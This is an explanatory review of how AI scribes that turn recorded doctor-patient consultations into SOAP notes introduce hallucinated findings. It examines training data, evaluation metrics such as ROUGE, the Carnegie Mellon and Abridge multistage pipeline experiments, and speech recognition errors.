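# Hallucinated Findings in AI Summaries of Doctor-Patient Conversations, and the Effect of Multistage Pipelines

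## How a consultation becomes a clinical note, and how false findings enter it

An AI scribe listens to a consultation between a clinician and a patient and drafts the clinical note, which the clinician then reviews and signs. Scribes exist because doctors spend so much of their day on records. *Towards an Automated SOAP Note* (Schloss and Konam, 2020) cites an estimate that doctors may spend as much as two hours on administrative work for every hour with patients. Some drafts contain hallucinated findings, which are symptoms, examinations, drugs or diagnoses that the consultation does not support. Once a clinician has signed the note, the next doctor to open the record has little reason to doubt it.

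Most AI scribes are multistage pipelines, in which one model's output becomes the input to another stage. A later stage can repeat, build on or catch an earlier stage's error, and it can also add its own. Since 2020 researchers have been testing whether splitting the work into more stages reduces or increases hallucinated findings in the note.

### From the recording to the signature

In an invented consultation, a woman tells her doctor that she has been short of breath on the stairs for two weeks and that her ankles swell in the evening. The doctor asks about chest pain, and she says she has had none. She says she takes digoxin every morning and thinks the dose is 250 micrograms. The doctor feels her pulse, says "eighty-eight, regular", and listens to her lungs without saying anything. The doctor tells her the problem could be her heart or her lungs, so she is to have a blood test and a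 heart tracing (an ECG) next week, and to ring if she gets worse. The consultation ends without either of them mentioning smoking.

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of how these products work, describes three computational stages and a human one. First, a microphone, often the one in a smartphone, captures the sound, and the device turns it into numbers. Speech recognition software then converts the recorded speech to a text transcript, and further software may label each stretch of speech as the doctor's or the patient's. Next, a language model turns the transcript into a draft note, following instructions about format. Finally, the clinician reads, corrects and signs the draft.

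A cascaded system transcribes the audio and then writes the note from the transcript. The transcript is an intermediate output, meaning material that one stage passes to the next. Kuhn points out that every stage after the microphone has access only to what the previous stage produced, not to the encounter itself. An audio-to-note system writes the note from the recording without producing a transcript.

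A deployed product follows the same steps. *Effect of a generative artificial intelligence digital scribe* reports a study of paediatric clinicians who used a scribe from the company Abridge. After families agreed to the recording, clinicians recorded visits on their own smartphones, which sent encrypted audio to cloud servers. Commercial speech recognition transcribed the audio, language models wrote the note, and the clinicians reviewed and edited it.

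In the invented visit, the doctor says nothing while examining the lungs, so that part of the examination never enters the pipeline. In one workflow in *AI-Assisted Medical Documentation in a Multilingual Swiss Health Care System*, the physician filled this gap by dictating any examination details into the recording after the appointment.

The result is usually a SOAP note, whose four parts are subjective, objective, assessment and plan. The table below gives Schloss and Konam's definition of each part, beside what a faithful note of the invented visit would contain.

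| Part | What belongs there | In the invented visit |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective | The patient's reports of symptoms, behaviour and past conditions | Short of breath on stairs for two weeks; ankles swell in the evening; no chest pain; takes digoxin, 250 micrograms each morning |
| Objective | The doctor's observations from examination and earlier tests | Pulse 88, regular |
| Assessment | The likely problem or problems | Breathlessness, from heart or lungs |
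| Plan | How to treat or investigate further | Blood test and ECG next week; ring if worse |

The objective part contains little, as it would for many real visits if the writer had only the conversation to work from. Schloss and Konam had annotators write SOAP notes from transcripts of 8,130 recorded visits and mark the utterances that supported each entry. In their training data, 63% of utterances supported nothing in the note, 19% supported the subjective part, and only 2% supported the objective part.

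### Fabrication, distortion, omission and inference

If the draft note for this woman says "Abdomen soft, non-tender" although nobody touched her abdomen, that is a fabrication, a hallucinated finding with no basis in the consultation. If it says "reports chest pain" although she denied having any, that is a distortion, a hallucinated finding that alters something said. If it leaves out her swollen ankles, that is an omission, a failure to include clinically relevant information from the consultation. Researchers generally count omissions separately, and they are harder for the signing doctor to spot because there is no sentence to check.

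All three occur in commercial products. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran identical consultations through three commercial scribes. In a chest-pain consultation, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and one scribe recorded an aspirin allergy, which could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin during a heart attack. Another patient was told that the full dose of paracetamol was up to two 500 mg tablets four times a day, but the note recorded half that. A doctor told a third patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included only the advice and not the diagnosis.

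A reader cannot tell from the finished note which stage introduced a false finding. If "reports chest pain" is false, speech recognition may have missed the word "no". Speaker labelling could also be the cause. Kuhn describes how a clinician's question, attributed to the wrong person, can become something the patient reported. Or the transcript could be correct, and the language model could have reversed the patient's answer while condensing it. Fixing the error requires checking the intermediate outputs.

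General research on summarisation uses two older terms, intrinsic hallucination for text that contradicts its source and extrinsic hallucination for text that adds to it. These correspond roughly to distortion and fabrication, respectively.

Inference is the difficult case. Digoxin is a heart drug, so if the draft lists "history of heart disease" for the woman on the stairs, it contains something that neither speaker said but that is very probably right. The example comes from *Generating SOAP Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations Using Modular Summarization Techniques* (Krishna, Khosla and colleagues, 2020), in which the model added a history of heart disease after reading a few lines where a patient confirmed taking digoxin. It also inferred high cholesterol from pravastatin. But when a doctor explained that a patient had leaky heart valves, a model invented an instruction by putting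 "check valves" under tests and appointments.

Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Literal Summarization*, argue that reasonable inference should not count as hallucination. They work at Augnito, a vendor in this market. Their scale has five tiers: direct statement, paraphrase (including a generic drug name in place of a brand name), inference, overreach with no inferential basis, and contradiction. Only overreach and contradiction count as errors. The argument has force because a patient with burning pain after meals and six months of daily ibuprofen probably has an ulcer, and an assessment that fails to name it is poor even if the doctor never said the word. If evaluators penalize such entries, developers will train models to leave them out. The choice of definition also changed the error rate on the same notes nearly fourfold.

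This tolerance allows too much. Vachhani and colleagues accept as inference, for example, advice to consider a specialist referral if symptoms persist, because guidelines recommend one, even though the physician never mentioned it. Their sample note also gives the patient a "15 pack-year" smoking history, equivalent to a pack a day for 15 years, but in the transcript he said only that he smoked for about fifteen years, not how much.

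A plausible inference can also do harm by making a question seem settled. In a case from *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), a patient with a cough received a diagnosis of diabetes insipidus, a disorder of water balance, and the model's summary described the cough as "likely a secondary symptom". The doctor had not linked the two, and a reader who believed the summary might not look for a chest infection. Whether such an inference is acceptable arguably depends on who made it. The assessment and the plan record a clinician's judgement, and even a well-founded guess by the software is a judgement the clinician did not express.

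The dispute arises because a sentence can be tested in two ways, by whether the conversation supports it and by whether it is true of the patient. If the woman's digoxin tablets are actually 125 micrograms, a note that says 250 is supported by the conversation but false. If the draft says "lungs clear", nothing in the recording supports it, but it may be true, because the doctor did listen to the lungs and may have heard nothing wrong. The doctor can confirm it from memory, but the model had no way to find out and would have been just as likely to write it if the lungs had been full of fluid. A finding counts as hallucinated if the conversation doesn't support it. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) uses a much wider definition that includes any misleading medical content a model generates, such as a wrong answer to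 a medical question. That definition suits a study of chatbots, but the narrower one is more practical for a scribe because a reviewer with the transcript can apply it without examining the patient.

### How a model writes a sentence that nobody said

A language model writes a note one piece at a time. The pieces are words or fragments of words. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next piece, given everything in front of it: the transcript, the format instructions and the part of the note it has already written. The system picks one of the likely pieces, appends it and repeats. If s stands for the transcript and instructions together, and w₁ to wₙ for the pieces of the note, the probability of the whole note is

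P(note | s) = P(w₁ | s) × P(w₂ | s, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | s, w₁ … wₙ₋₁)

Each probability in this product depends on both the text in front of the model and the patterns it learned from its training data, and nothing in the output shows which had more influence on a given piece. The transcript usually dominates where it is clear, so after "pulse" the model will almost certainly write 88. If the transcript has no relevant information, the learned patterns determine what the model writes.

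That happens most easily when the format calls for an entry. Suppose the template for the breathless woman has a heading for smoking, which nobody discussed, and that 70% of the training notes with that heading continue with "non-smoker", 29% with some other smoking history and 1% with "not discussed". The most likely continuation is then "non-smoker", which reads as naturally as the lines around it. An instruction to write "not discussed" for missing items makes that phrase more likely, because instructions are part of s, but it does not rule out the other continuations.

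Krishna and colleagues gave two language models, both small by present standards, short extracts from a conversation and had them write a line for a named section of the note. When the extract had nothing to do with the section, the models sometimes wrote something common in that section, such as that the patient does not smoke or has had a flu shot. Given a remark about an old leg fracture, one model wrote "patient had a flu shot in the past" for the immunisations section. For medications, the other wrote Xarelto, a blood thinner that does not appear in the extract.

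Today's models are far more capable, but products built on them still fill gaps with invented details. When a patient's name was inaudible in one of Fox and colleagues' recordings, a scribe called the patient "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. The scribes in that study had no patient record to consult, whereas a clinic's own system would normally supply the name. In every confirmed case of this type, the scribe invented a detail without flagging that the information was missing, but Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products did flag missing information.

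### What clinicians' notes teach a model

Filling a gap with a common value is a bigger problem because the training notes contain more than what people said. Doctors also write down what they saw and felt when examining the patient, what was already in the record, and stock phrases they add from habit.

*ACI-BENCH* (Yim, Fu and colleagues, 2023) is a public test set of 207 role-played visits, each with a transcript and a note that an automatic system drafted and experts rewrote. The visits began as marketing demonstrations, and the notes contained invented record entries for realism. Before release, four annotators marked text that had no basis in the dialogue. They found normal examination results ("Supple without thyromegaly or lymphadenopathy", of a neck), a blood pressure of 124/82, denials of ear pain and hearing loss, reasons for ordering a scan, and the sentence "All questions were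 answered." The team deleted the marked passages but deliberately left in some unsupported details, such as the "type II" in "diabetes type II", where a deletion would have damaged the note.

Those additions were staged, but the team also compared 163 real family-medicine visits with their notes and could match 84% of the note sentences to something in the transcript. The other 16% includes section headings as well as unsupported content, so at most 16% of the sentences had no spoken basis at all.

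Examination findings are a large part of the gap between the conversation and the note. In *Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Cost-Effective, Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024) left the objective section out of their system's notes because their physician co-authors considered it impractical to say every examination detail aloud during a visit.

Developers train the model on transcripts paired with clinicians' notes, adjusting it so that each piece of a note becomes more probable given the transcript, whether or not the transcript supports it. If a doctor examined a patient and wrote "lungs clear", but the transcript doesn't mention lungs, the model can improve its score only by making that phrase more probable for similar transcripts. After enough examples, it writes "lungs clear" because similar notes tend to contain it, even for patients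 whose lungs nobody examined.

Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, tested this cause directly by removing unsupported facts from the training examples and counting the unsupported facts in the summaries the models then wrote. They used hospital discharge documents, not conversations. The models turned the "brief hospital course", a doctor's account of the admission, into a plain-language summary for the patient.

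Two sixth-year medical students, both working in hospital, first labelled 100 doctor-written summaries. They treated the hospital course as the only source of truth about the patient, but allowed general advice such as taking medicines as prescribed. They marked each unsupported, contradicted or incorrect passage with one of eleven labels, working separately and then settling their differences by discussion. They found 286 such passages, nearly three per summary. Fifteen contradicted the source, and almost all the others were unsupported additions. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that these are usually not doctors' errors, because the doctor may have known the fact from another part of the record or from a change just before discharge.

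The team then deleted or replaced the marked passages by hand, giving them two versions of the same 100 examples. They trained Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on each version. They also prompted GPT-4 with five examples from one version, five from the other, or none. Each of the five set-ups summarised the same 20 new cases, and the students labelled the results in shuffled order.

| Model and examples | Unsupported or wrong facts per summary | Total in 20 summaries | Key facts missing per summary |
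|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 100 original | 2.60 | 52 | 3.77 |
| Llama 2, 100 cleaned | 1.55 | 31 | 3.73 |
| GPT-4, 5 original | 0.70 | 14 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4, 5 cleaned | 0.40 | 8 | 0.97 |
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.45 | 9 | 0.82 |

The number of false facts in Llama 2's summaries fell by 40%, and the model left out no more key facts than before. One summary from the version trained on the original examples included an instruction to raise a diabetes drug to 1,000 mg twice a day, a dose that did not appear in the source. The number of passages with false facts in GPT-4's summaries fell from 14 to 8, a difference Hegselmann and colleagues call marginal.

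The numbers are small, and the labelling was difficult. The two students agreed on only a little over half of the passages before discussing them. Even so, the Llama 2 result is good evidence that unsupported facts in training examples cause some, but not all, of the unsupported facts in the output. After the cleaning, 31 remained, and GPT-4 produced nine with no examples to copy. Both models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date. The mechanism should apply at least as strongly to consultations, because doctors write down examination findings that nobody said aloud.

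Wang and colleagues saw the same problem when they gave Llama 2 extra training on discharge summaries before teaching it to write clinic notes. The model picked up the style of the summaries and hallucinated more. Later rounds of training, on model-written notes in a fixed format and on physicians' preferences, reduced the hallucinations. Wang and colleagues based this account on reading example outputs and did not count the hallucinations.

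### Scores that never look at the conversation

To check quickly whether a change has improved the notes, developers have for years mostly compared each generated note with a reference note that a human wrote or edited for the same visit. ACI-Bench supplies such reference notes. *PriMock57* (Papadopoulos Korfiatis, Sarac and colleagues, 2022) does too, providing audio, transcripts and the clinicians' own notes for 57 mock UK primary-care consultations with actors as patients.

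The most common score is ROUGE, which measures word overlap between the generated note and a reference note. ROUGE-1 counts the single words they share, ROUGE-2 counts shared pairs of adjacent words, and ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that occurs in both in the same order. Researchers usually report the F1 value, 2PR/(P + R), which combines precision P (the share of the generated note's words that also occur in the reference) with recall R (the share of the reference's words that also occur in the generated note).

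ROUGE-1 can score a false sentence higher than a true one. Suppose the reference for the breathless woman reads "denies chest pain". The false draft "reports chest pain" shares two of its three words with the reference, so P and R are both 0.67 and ROUGE-1 is 0.67. The true draft "no pain in the chest" shares two of its five words, so P is 0.40, R is 0.67 and ROUGE-1 is 0.50.

Concept F1 applies the same calculation to medical terms. ACI-Bench's version, MEDCON, looks up each note's terms in a standard medical vocabulary and compares the two sets. That removes the penalty for different filler words. But MEDCON ignores whether a note affirms or denies a term, so "denies chest pain" and "reports chest pain" both yield "chest pain" and match perfectly.

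Krishna and colleagues ran two baselines that show how little these scores can depend on the patient. In the first, a random note from the training data, written for a different patient, scored a ROUGE-1 of 34.99 out of 100 against the reference note for the visit. In the second, the unedited passages of the actual conversation that supported the reference note scored 33.07. Concept F1 distinguishes better between patients. On ACI-Bench, a note taken from the most similar training visit scored 33.30, while a note by GPT-4 scored 57.78. But the raw transcript, with no summarising, scored 55.65.

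Neither score checks whether each statement in a note is supported by the transcript, so a worse model can rank above a better one. In Hegselmann and colleagues' study, an older model trained on about 80,000 doctors' summaries had the best ROUGE scores, but GPT-4 did clearly better when the two medical students rated the summaries. The older model had learned to write as the doctors did, which included adding unsupported facts. Similarly, if the breathless woman's doctor listened to her lungs and wrote "lungs clear" in the reference note without saying so aloud, a draft that omits the phrase gets a lower score even though it matches the conversation.

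## Selecting utterances before writing the note: the Carnegie Mellon and Abridge experiments

A note is easier to check against its conversation if someone has recorded which turns support each sentence. Annotators working with Abridge did this for thousands of real visits. Krishna and colleagues, at Carnegie Mellon University, used 6,862 of those visits to build what they describe as the first systems to draft an entire SOAP note from a conversation. They compared four designs that divide the work into progressively more steps, so their study is also an early test of whether extra stages help.

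### Notes that cite their evidence

Nearly all the visits were to cardiologists or family doctors, and they lasted a little over nine minutes on average. Human transcribers produced the transcripts. Annotators who had worked in jobs such as medical transcription and billing then wrote a note from each one. The notes averaged 27 sentences, under up to 15 headings such as medications, immunisations and social history. For each sentence, the annotators marked the turns in the conversation that supported it. A turn that supports at least one sentence of the note is called a noteworthy utterance. Sentences had 3.84 supporting turns on average, but most often one.

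The annotators worked only from the conversation, so their notes should contain few of the examination findings that doctors often record without saying aloud.

Annotators often disagree about what counts as evidence, though. Schloss and Konam had pairs of annotators work independently on the same 599 short visits from a similar Abridge dataset, and measured how well one person's choices predicted the other's. The F1 was 0.51 for the subjective and objective parts, 0.38 for the plan and 0.30 for the assessment. Some of this disagreement is harmless, because a patient may mention diabetes many times and two annotators can cite different mentions for the same sentence. But developers train selection software on these choices and score it against them, so even very good software would get a modest score.

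### Four designs

In Conv2Note, a writing model reads the whole transcript and produces the whole note in a single step. Ext2Note first uses a selecting model to pick out the turns that are probably noteworthy, and the writing model produces the note from those. In Ext2Sec, the selecting model also predicts which headings each turn belongs under, and the writing model produces each section from that section's turns alone. Cluster2Sent also sorts each section's turns into groups, and the writing model produces one sentence from each group.

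In the invented visit from the previous section, the breathless woman says she takes digoxin every morning and that she thinks the dose is 250 micrograms. If Cluster2Sent works as intended, the selecting model marks both remarks for the medications heading and the grouping rule puts them together. The writing model then receives only those two remarks and the name of the heading. It should write "digoxin 250 micrograms every morning".

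The grouping rule is based only on the distance between turns. Two turns selected for the same heading go into one group if no more than a set number of turns separates them, and groups keep merging until none are that close. This crude rule works because people tend to finish one subject before starting another. Of the annotators' own groups of two or more turns, 82% were unbroken stretches of conversation.

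Krishna and colleagues used two kinds of writing model, a pointer-generator network, which is small and can copy words directly from its input, and T5, which is larger and was already trained on a lot of general text. T5's memory use grows with the square of its input length, and a whole visit would not fit on a processor with 48 gigabytes of memory. They therefore ran Conv2Note only with the pointer-generator, which complicates some of the comparisons below.

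### What a noisy selection costs

Krishna and colleagues trained the writing models in the three multistage designs on turns that the annotators had marked. In real use nobody has marked the turns, so the writing model works from whatever the selecting model picks. They tested the designs with both the marked turns and the model's picks. The scores below are ROUGE-1, the word-overlap measure, out of 100.

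| Design | Writing model | With the annotators' selections | With predicted selections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2Note | Pointer-generator | 49.56 (no selection step) | 49.56 (no selection step) |
| Ext2Note | Pointer-generator | 52.95 | 50.50 |
| Ext2Sec | Pointer-generator | 61.00 | 55.74 |
| Cluster2Sent | Pointer-generator | 63.63 | 55.60 |
| Ext2Sec | T5-Small | 62.37 | 56.00 |
| Cluster2Sent | T5-Small | 66.50 | 57.14 |

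Every additional step raised the score when the selections were correct. Cluster2Sent with T5-Small lost more than nine points when it used predicted selections instead, although it still beat Conv2Note. Almost all of that loss came from selecting the turns rather than grouping them. When the team applied the distance rule to the annotators' selections, T5-Small still scored 66.08.

The pointer-generator rows give the fairest comparison of designs because only the pipeline changes. Most of the gain came from sorting turns by section. Grouping them as well added 2.6 points when the selections were correct, but nothing when the selections were predicted and contained mistakes.

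The best selecting model had a micro-F1 of 41.1 out of 100. Micro-F1 pools the decisions about every turn and heading before calculating F1. The model was right in 96.5% of those decisions, but a model that never selected anything would be right about 97% of the time, because most turns belong under few headings or none.

Human annotators also disagree, so 41.1 overstates how often the writing model receives something useless. Even so, more than a third of the turns the selecting model assigned to immunisations, and 40% of those it assigned to social history, were turns the annotators had not marked for that heading.

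Two features of the design make these mistakes dangerous. During training, the heading "immunisations" always came with turns that supported a sentence about immunisations, so the writing model never had an example in which the right answer was to write nothing. And Cluster2Sent produces exactly one sentence for every group of turns, so the model cannot leave a section blank once a group has been assigned to it. Yet some sections should be blank for most visits. The annotators' notes averaged only 0.11 sentences on immunisations and 0.27 on social history.

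### How a group of turns becomes a false sentence

The invented claims in the previous section that patients had received flu shots or did not smoke came from irrelevant groups of utterances. Krishna and colleagues therefore conclude that the quality of the note depends heavily on whether the selecting model assigns utterances to the right section of the note.

A group of relevant utterances can also cause errors if it is too small. Suppose a doctor names a drug and, several turns later, says "take it twice a day". If only the second remark reaches the writing model, "it" has no referent. In such cases the T5 models often substituted a word that was frequent in the training notes, such as "daughter" for "she", or "lisinopril", a common blood pressure drug, for a reference to a medicine. Better selection would reduce this problem but might not remove it. If the annotators cited only the "take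 it" remark for a sentence that names the drug, training would reward the model for guessing the name.

A note can be flawed even when each group of utterances behind it is sound. One patient was asked about chest pain twice, first about the present and later about the moments before a past fall. Cluster2Sent summarised the two exchanges separately. The resulting note included both a denial and a confirmation of chest pain, with no indication that one answer was about the past. Each sentence was supported by its own group, but no later step compared the two.

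The note generated for a published sample visit contains a related error. The team altered drugs and diseases in the sample to protect the patient. The doctor considers metformin once a day but then proposes a different drug "instead of using Metformin this time". The generated note lists "metformin once a day" under prescriptions. The annotator's reference note lists metformin there too, so the mistake would raise a score based on that reference.

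Some distortions arise even when the group contains all the necessary information. In one example, a doctor says that amlodipine is a good pill for high blood pressure, that the patient's pressure is now a bit low, and that the dose will be halved. The pointer-generator correctly wrote "high blood pressure" under past medical history, but T5, the better writing model overall, wrote "low blood pressure".

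### Counting usable sentences

ROUGE cannot separate true sentences from false ones, so the team also had the notes read by raters who had helped create the dataset and knew the note format well. For each of 45 conversations, the raters read notes from three systems in random order, without knowing which system had produced each note. They labelled every sentence, and a sentence counted as usable if it was factually correct, coherent and not repetitive.

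| | Conv2Note, pointer-generator | Cluster2Sent, pointer-generator | Cluster2Sent, T5-Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usable sentences | 62.0% | 69.0% | 74.7% |
| Sentences per note | 21.2 | 28.2 | 28.4 |
| Total sentences | 956 | 1,268 | 1,277 |
| Incoherent | 162 | 158 | 58 |
| Repetitive | 96 | 127 | 147 |
| False | 100 | 116 | 125 |

Only the first two columns compare designs with the same type of writing model, so dividing the work added seven percentage points. Replacing the pointer-generator with T5-Base raised the figure further, to 74.7%, but nobody knows how T5-Base would have done with the whole conversation. The team repeated the experiment on 20 business meetings, where the figures were 27.2%, 30.2% and 59.5%. Dividing the work added only three points there, while changing the writing model added 29.

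For hallucinated findings, the last row of the table matters more than the first. The number of false sentences per note rose from 2.2 with Conv2Note to 2.6 and 2.8 with the two versions of Cluster2Sent because the notes got longer. Raters labeled sentences true or false only if they were neither repetitive nor incoherent. The share of labeled sentences that were false fell from 14.3% to 11.8% with the new design and was 11.7% with the new writing model. With a sample of 45 visits, this drop could be due to chance.

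Most of the improvement in usable sentences was in readability. Incoherent sentences fell from 17% of the total to 12% when the design changed, and to 5% when T5-Base replaced the pointer-generator. This helps a doctor who has to edit the draft, but it also removes a warning sign, because an incoherent sentence is easier to notice and delete than a fluent error such as "patient had a flu shot in the past".

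The longer notes did not necessarily cover more of the visit. The raters scored comprehensiveness on a five-point scale, giving 2.44 to Conv2Note, 2.42 to Cluster2Sent with the same type of writing model, and 2.76 to Cluster2Sent with T5-Base.

### Simulated speech errors

All of these results used transcripts typed by people, which AI scribes do not have. To imitate speech recognition errors, Krishna and colleagues replaced random words with similar-sounding ones, as if "ankle" had been transcribed as "uncle". They first tested models trained on clean text on the altered transcripts. Then they trained the models on transcripts with the same rate of word replacement and tested them again. The table shows ROUGE-1 scores.

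| System | Clean throughout | Trained clean, tested with 10% errors | Trained and tested with 10% errors | Trained and tested with 30% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conv2Note, pointer-generator | 49.56 | 46.52 | 48.85 | 45.16 |
| Cluster2Sent, pointer-generator | 55.60 | 51.84 | 54.68 | 53.69 |
| Cluster2Sent, T5-Base | 57.51 | 54.88 | 56.35 | 55.90 |

When the models had not seen such errors in training, the pipeline with the pointer-generator lost 3.8 points, slightly more than the single step's 3.0. Training on equally noisy text recovered about three quarters of the loss for both. With 30% errors in both training and test data, Conv2Note scored 4.4 points below its clean score, while both versions of Cluster2Sent scored less than two points below theirs. So the extra stages did not make the system more sensitive to errors when its training and test data had the same kind of noise.

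The recovery is plausible because the replacements sound like the original words. If a drug name often turns into the same few words, a model can learn to map them back. Real speech recognition errors are less regular, since software also drops words and attributes turns to the wrong speaker. Schloss and Konam trained a classifier on real speech recognition output and found that it became better at telling who was speaking, but not at deciding which section a turn belonged to. ROUGE barely changes when "no" becomes "now", and no one counted the false sentences in the notes from the damaged transcripts.

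The experiment also shows how the main weakness of Cluster2Sent might have been fixed. The team trained the writing models on damaged words but not on wrongly selected turns. Training on wrongly selected turns would have been harder because an irrelevant group has no matching sentence in the annotators' notes, so the team would have had to add examples in which the correct output was empty.

### How errors compound

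The effect of a noisy first stage depends on how the second stage responds to bad input. Suppose a note has n groups, and a share q of them are irrelevant to their heading. The writing model fabricates a finding from an irrelevant group with probability a, and from a relevant group with probability b. The expected number of fabrications per note is then

n × [q × a + (1 − q) × b]

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A note has 10 groups, and the writing model fabricates from 40% of irrelevant groups and 5% of relevant ones. With perfect selection, the expected number of fabrications per note is 10 × 0.05 = 0.5. If 2 of the 10 groups are irrelevant, it is 2 × 0.40 + 8 × 0.05 = 1.2. The expected number of fabrications more than doubles although the second stage has not changed, and two thirds of them come from the two irrelevant groups.

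A developer can reduce either factor. Cutting the number of irrelevant groups from 2 to 1 lowers the total to 0.85. Training the writing model to produce no output more often, so that it fabricates from only 10% of irrelevant groups, lowers it to 0.6. In this example, the second change lowers the total more and does not require a better selecting model.

By the same arithmetic, if a single-step system reading the whole conversation would produce one fabrication per note, a pipeline does better as long as fewer than about one group in seven is irrelevant. Above that proportion, selection errors add more fabrications than the writing model avoids by having less to read.

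A stricter selecting model lets through fewer irrelevant groups but also discards more relevant turns. This can cause omissions, because the writing model cannot report a symptom it never receives. In Krishna and colleagues' system, the selecting model found only 12% of the turns that supported an entry about allergies.

### What later systems kept

The mismatch between training and use soon appeared in another pipeline. In *Leveraging Pretrained Models for Automatic Summarization of Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Zhang, Negrinho and colleagues (2021) had one model summarise pieces of a conversation and a second rewrite the partial summaries as a single history of present illness, the narrative part of the note. They trained one version of the first model on stretches of conversation that closely resembled a sentence in a human summary. New visits have no human summary to compare with, so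 in use the model had to write a sentence for every window of eight turns, including windows of small talk.

Zhang and colleagues had expected the second model to learn to discard the resulting noise, but it did not do so reliably. They suspect that it let through medical content invented from pieces of the conversation that contained none. This version did not consistently beat a single model that read as much of the conversation as would fit. Another version, which used longer pieces and repeated the opening of the conversation in each, got better ROUGE scores. Longer pieces are more likely to contain something of medical interest.

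In *Extract and Abstract with BART for Clinical Notes from Doctor-Patient Conversations*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2022) tried the obvious remedy of training the writing model on real selections. Their classifier picked the turns relevant to the history of present illness, and the writing model learned from those picks, including the mistakes. For comparison, they gave another copy of the writing model the first 640 words of each conversation. This truncation did as well as the best selection method on ROUGE, but selection did better on medical terms. Of the medical terms in its summaries, 66% also occurred in the reference summaries, compared with 63% for truncation.

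Su and colleagues suspect that the gaps between selected turns made the text harder to follow, which would also explain the guessed drug names in the earlier study. Using a more accurate classifier to label turns did not help either, as their most accurate one led to slightly worse summaries than the second most accurate one. Removing the mismatch is therefore not enough if selection also removes the context needed to understand a turn.

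Ramprasad, Ferracane and Selvaraj (2023) worked on the second stage alone in *Generating more faithful and consistent SOAP notes using attribute-specific parameters*. They used 146,920 pairs of evidence and summary from Abridge, and added a separate set of adjustable weights for each part of the SOAP note so that the model could learn what to look for in each. One of their measures, which covers distinctions such as whether a patient confirms or denies a symptom, or starts or stops a drug, rose from an F1 of 24.9 to 28.1 out of 100. A medical expert who compared 60 pairs of summaries also found the new model more accurate.

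Every test used evidence that people had marked, and Ramprasad and colleagues acknowledge that predicted evidence could make the summaries less accurate. In the formula above, they lowered b but did not measure q or a. One of their examples also shows that the human reference can be doubtful. A patient says that "breathing has been doing great", but the reference reads "Patient had shortness of breath". They present their model's "Patient had breathing problem" as a successful inference and GPT-3.5's failure to find a breathing problem as a weakness, although GPT-3.5 was closer judging by the conversation alone.

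Current language models can read an entire visit, so the original practical reason for selecting turns no longer applies. Some systems still divide the note into sections but no longer select turns. The telehealth scribe described in *A Custom-Built Ambient Scribe Reduces Cognitive Load and Documentation Burden* (2025) sends the transcript to GPT-4o in three parallel requests, each for a different part of the note, and follows each with a request to verify the result. The AI does not write the objective section.

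*SpecialtyScribe* (Goyal, Rastogi and colleagues, 2025) still uses a form of selection to write notes for cancer clinics. One model extracts facts from the transcript. Software then drops facts that resemble nothing in the transcript and retrieves passages related to the remaining facts. A second model writes each part of the note from these facts and passages. The passages restore some of the context that is lost when a note is written from selected content alone.

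Specialists rated the notes for 21 visits on a scale up to 4. The full pipeline scored 3.17, compared with 3.07 without the retrieval and checking step and 2.51 when the writing model received the raw transcript. The last figure probably understates what a single step can do, because Goyal and colleagues had trained that model on extracted facts and short passages. A full transcript was unlike its training data, just as a bad group was unlike Cluster2Sent's. GPT-4o, reading the full transcript in one step, scored 3.28. On these ratings, then, a strong model can match a specialised pipeline without any selection, although the pipeline's models were far smaller and cheaper to run. The ratings combine accuracy with completeness, organisation and style, so they do not show which system had the fewest hallucinated findings.

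The most promising descendant selects inside the model. Dkhissi, Vielzeuf and colleagues (2026), in *JYVA at BeTraC*, built an audio-to-note system with a component that condenses the recording into 96 units of information, divided equally among the subjective part of the note, the objective part, and the assessment and plan together. They trained this component, froze it, and then trained the writing model on its actual output plus the full audio. The writing model therefore learns from the same kind of selection it will receive in use, and it can still find in the audio whatever the selection missed.

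The share of conversations whose note had at least one detected problem was 15.5% when the model was trained without the component and 7.5% when it was trained with it. The problems were mostly numbers, such as an invented blood pressure, that an automatic check could not match to the conversation or the reference note. Dkhissi and colleagues devised the check themselves. Because it matches words, it would miss a denied symptom recorded as present.

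## Speech recognition errors, and systems that write from audio directly

AI scribes start from a recording of the consultation. In a cascaded system, speech recognition software transcribes the recording, and the language model reads only the transcript. Developers usually rate the software by its word error rate. They compare its transcript with one that a person typed, count the words the software replaced, dropped or added, and divide by the number of words in the human transcript.

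word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words in the human transcript

Word error rate counts every word equally. Suppose the breathless woman from the invented visit says "um, well, I take, you know, digoxin every morning", which is nine words. A transcript that drops "um", "well", "you" and "know" has a word error rate of 44%, though it keeps all the medical information. Another transcript makes one error, replacing "digoxin" with "doxepin", an antidepressant. Its word error rate is 11%, but the note may now list a drug she doesn't take and leave out the one she does.

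Word error rates on medical conversations can be high. Binici, Kashyap and colleagues (2024), in *MEDSAGE*, tested three recognisers on the mock consultations in PriMock57. The large version of Whisper, an open model from OpenAI, had a word error rate of 25%, a tiny version had 44%, and an older model, Wav2vec2, had 45%. Sanni, Abdullahi and colleagues (2025), in *Afrispeech-Dialog*, recorded simulated conversations in African-accented English. A newer large version of Whisper had a word error rate of 24% on the medical conversations and 19% on the general ones. Sanni and colleagues suspect that the medical rate was higher because of drug names, diagnoses and numbers, which are the most important words in a clinical note.

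They also tested three programs that label who is speaking. In nine medical conversations, the best program missed the speaker or named the wrong one for 31% of the time. Word error rate doesn't count these mistakes, although they can make a doctor's question look like a symptom the patient reported.

### Sentences that nobody spoke

Speech recognisers sometimes mishear words. In one of Binici and colleagues' examples, "I took a Tylenol" became "I shook tie-and-all". A language model may correct the phrase, omit it or guess wrongly, but anyone who reads the transcript can see that something went wrong. Recognisers also produce fluent text for stretches when nobody spoke, and these errors are much harder to notice.

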